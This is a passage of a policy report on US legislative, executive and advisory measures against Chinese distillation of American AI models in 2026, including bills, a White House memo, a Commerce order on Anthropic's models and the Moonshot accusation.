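The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). There is no sign that it adopted Huizenga's amendment before the vote. AI was prominent in both chambers' proposals, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with the House's.

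H.R. 8283 had still not become law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Huizenga's amendment would have added a separate division on model theft to the defence bill. The latest version of that legislation, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has nine divisions, none named after his bill. A shorter provision on distillation could still appear in one of them, such as "Other Matters". H.R. 8283 is therefore best described as having passed a committee.

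### The chip bills

The Select Committee recommended six other bills in April, all about chips. Two concern legal sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern. The bureau's rules already require licences for the most powerful chips, but the bureau can loosen those rules by itself, as it did for the H200 in January. The SCALE Act would base export limits on what China can make, so Chinese companies could not import an advanced chip unless China mass-produces an equivalent.

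The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau control the rental of chips over the internet the way it controls exports. Under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, the government would first ask allies to adopt the same restrictions, then act alone where they did not.

The other two bills are meant to make the controls harder to evade. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have security features that help detect smuggling. The STOP Shells Act would extend restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, similar to the ownership rule Anthropic adopted for its own customers in September 2025. The act would matter if the government blacklisted DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, because blacklisted companies have sometimes continued operating through new subsidiaries.

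Congress was working on some of these bills before Anthropic connected chips with distillation. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act. Anthropic's February statement may have helped the bills' supporters.

None of the six appears to have become law by early December. Chip controls were still controversial in November, when Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

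### The White House memo of 23 April

A week after the committee's report, Michael Kratsios issued a White House memo accusing foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* described it as a statement of policy, without the force of an executive order or a regulation. The memo directed federal departments to share intelligence about distillation with American AI companies, help them strengthen their defences and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. It announced no sanctions or additions to the Entity List.

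The memo took effect without a vote in Congress, so it is the only official measure on distillation that the government could start carrying out immediately. The amount of intelligence the departments have shared since then is not public. 何 reported that the memo also described two existing laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act, as inadequate against large-scale distillation. This supports passing new legislation more than it supports prosecuting under those laws.

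Kratsios said the government had evidence of the campaigns but did not say where it came from. Anthropic had called them "industrial-scale campaigns" in February, and the memo, as quoted in Moolenaar's press release, uses the same phrase. White House officials may have taken it from Anthropic or from Moolenaar's committee, which had quoted it a week earlier. The only other evidence that Anthropic influenced the memo is the timing.

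By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were warning one another about distillation without waiting for the government. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft in 2023. When one company detects a pattern of attack, it tells the others. When Anthropic asked for clearer antitrust rules in June, it was therefore seeking to expand an existing arrangement.

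The memo came three weeks before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to The Next Web, China wanted the United States to take more than 1,000 Chinese companies off its restricted lists. The publication asked whether the memo would lead to enforcement or serve as a bargaining position. Seven months later there had been more accusations but no known enforcement. That fits the bargaining explanation better but doesn't prove it, since investigations can take longer than seven months.

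### The June order against Anthropic's models

The government's strongest action over access to Claude was the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest models. The order had nothing to do with distillation. Mythos is very good at finding security flaws in software, so Anthropic had given it only to a small group of partners. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public that week.

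The department used its power to control the export of technology that it believes could reach a foreign military or intelligence agency. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the department gave no public explanation. Anthropic believed the department acted because Amazon researchers had warned the government of a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was.

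Anthropic disabled both models for Americans too, probably because it could not quickly establish the nationality of every user, including those who used Claude through another company's product.

Officials had earlier considered export controls when they learned that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but they held off after Anthropic withdrew that access. Relations were also poor because Anthropic had refused during the winter to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and officials had labeled it a national security risk.

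On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick what risk the department had seen and whether other companies should expect similar orders. They called the order a significant new use of export powers. The order set a precedent by treating access to a model as something the department could control like an export. Only two months earlier, the Select Committee had urged Congress to provide for such control.

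The precedent could in principle be useful against distillation, but the order shows how imprecise such a control can be. Anthropic already refused customers in China, and the distillers got in by hiding who they were. A ban on foreign users would immediately block foreigners who gave their real identity, while a reseller with a false American identity might continue until Anthropic detected it.

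The restriction did not last long. The Moonshot employee's remark that K3 came out two weeks after Fable suggests Fable was back by about the start of July.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model it had launched the week before. The charge (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*) went further than the April memo by naming a company, its product and the model it had allegedly copied.

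He presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3, as Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. AI researchers disagreed about whether there had been time to use them. Fable was first released publicly in the second week of June, about five weeks before K3. The Commerce Department's order took it offline within days, and it had probably been back for only about two weeks when K3 appeared.

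Either interval is too short for Fable to have contributed to K3's pretraining, which would take months for a model of that size. But it is long enough for Moonshot to have collected answers from Fable and used some of them in the last stages of post-training. Moonshot could also have used the answers for something other than K3. Kratsios's claim that Moonshot targeted Fable is therefore easier to believe than the claim that Fable contributed much to K3.

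Anthropic was probably the source of at least part of the accusation, because it holds the records of who queried Fable. But Kratsios did not say so, and the government could have had its own intelligence. Anthropic's September figures support the charge that Moonshot was distilling Claude models at the time, though they do not show how many exchanges involved Fable.

Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that K3's release had squeezed a year of unresolved argument about AI policy into a few days. The release did not lead to any known penalty for Moonshot.

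### The September advisory

In their joint advisory, published on 8 September, the NSA, FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Zhipu and StepFun. According to EconoTimes, the agencies said that Chinese firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Agencies use advisories to warn companies about a threat and explain how to respond, but an advisory imposes no duties on those companies and no penalties on the accused.

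The agencies' list shares five companies with the one Anthropic published two days later. Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime, and the agencies also named StepFun, which Anthropic has not publicly accused. The agencies therefore probably had information from other AI companies or from their own investigations. Each side may have known what the other was about to publish, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

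Six weeks later, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed another advisory measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing around open models. A technical agency may do that better than a bill that refers to each company's terms of service.

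Harrigan argued that China is deliberately holding back its spending. He thinks it can stay six to 12 months behind at 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake the United States if the American AI market falters. He offered no evidence of such a plan in the interview. Chinese companies' efforts to obtain American chips suggest that many would spend more on computing power if they could. The bill had only been proposed when Johnson reported on it in October.

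### Sanctions and China's response

Hansen's November article called for the passage of H.R. 8283 and for Entity List sanctions against Chinese laboratories. The call for sanctions implies that the Commerce Department had not listed the laboratories for distillation by then. No later decision has come to light.

The department has the legal power to list companies, since the standard of proof is low and the government's own security agencies have publicly accused six of them. It may be holding back because it wants to avoid disrupting relations with Beijing, doubts that listing would work, or does not want to disclose its evidence if a company challenges the decision.

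China's response has also been mostly verbal. In September, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The United States has imposed no new penalties, so China has had little reason to carry out the threat, and it has announced no measure known to be a direct reply to the distillation charges. Adding Chinese companies to the Entity List would show whether China will follow through.

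### How the measures compare with Anthropic's requests

The table sets the five requests in Anthropic's June letter beside the nearest official measure.

| Request | Nearest official measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share intelligence with AI companies | White House memo | In effect, but not binding |
| | Reporting channel in H.R. 8283 | Passed by a committee |
| Clarify the antitrust rules | Senators' proposed exemption for AI companies | Proposed |
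| Strengthen chip export controls | AI OVERWATCH, SCALE, MATCH and Chip Security Acts | No sign of enactment |
| Close the route through overseas data centres | Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House |
| Penalise large-scale extraction | Sanctions in H.R. 8283 | Passed by a committee |
| | Entity List review of three companies | Recommended by a committee |

The government has made the most progress on sharing intelligence, the easiest request to meet because it needs no new law and gives China little to retaliate against. The requests that would hurt Chinese companies, or American companies that sell to them, all still depend on Congress or on a decision the Commerce Department has not made.

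The Select Committee's report, H.R. 8283 and the White House memo all date from April, so they cannot be responses to Anthropic's letter of 10 June. In that letter, Anthropic was partly asking for things that officials had already proposed. If Anthropic influenced the April measures, it did so through its February statement or through contacts that are not public.

Antitrust is the only area where the known official effort came after the letter. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an exemption for AI companies to the defence bill. It is uncertain whether this effort was connected to the letter, because Gold linked its importance to the debate over AI safety, on which the companies also wanted to cooperate. An exemption written for safety cooperation might or might not let Anthropic and OpenAI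 exchange a suspected distiller's payment details.
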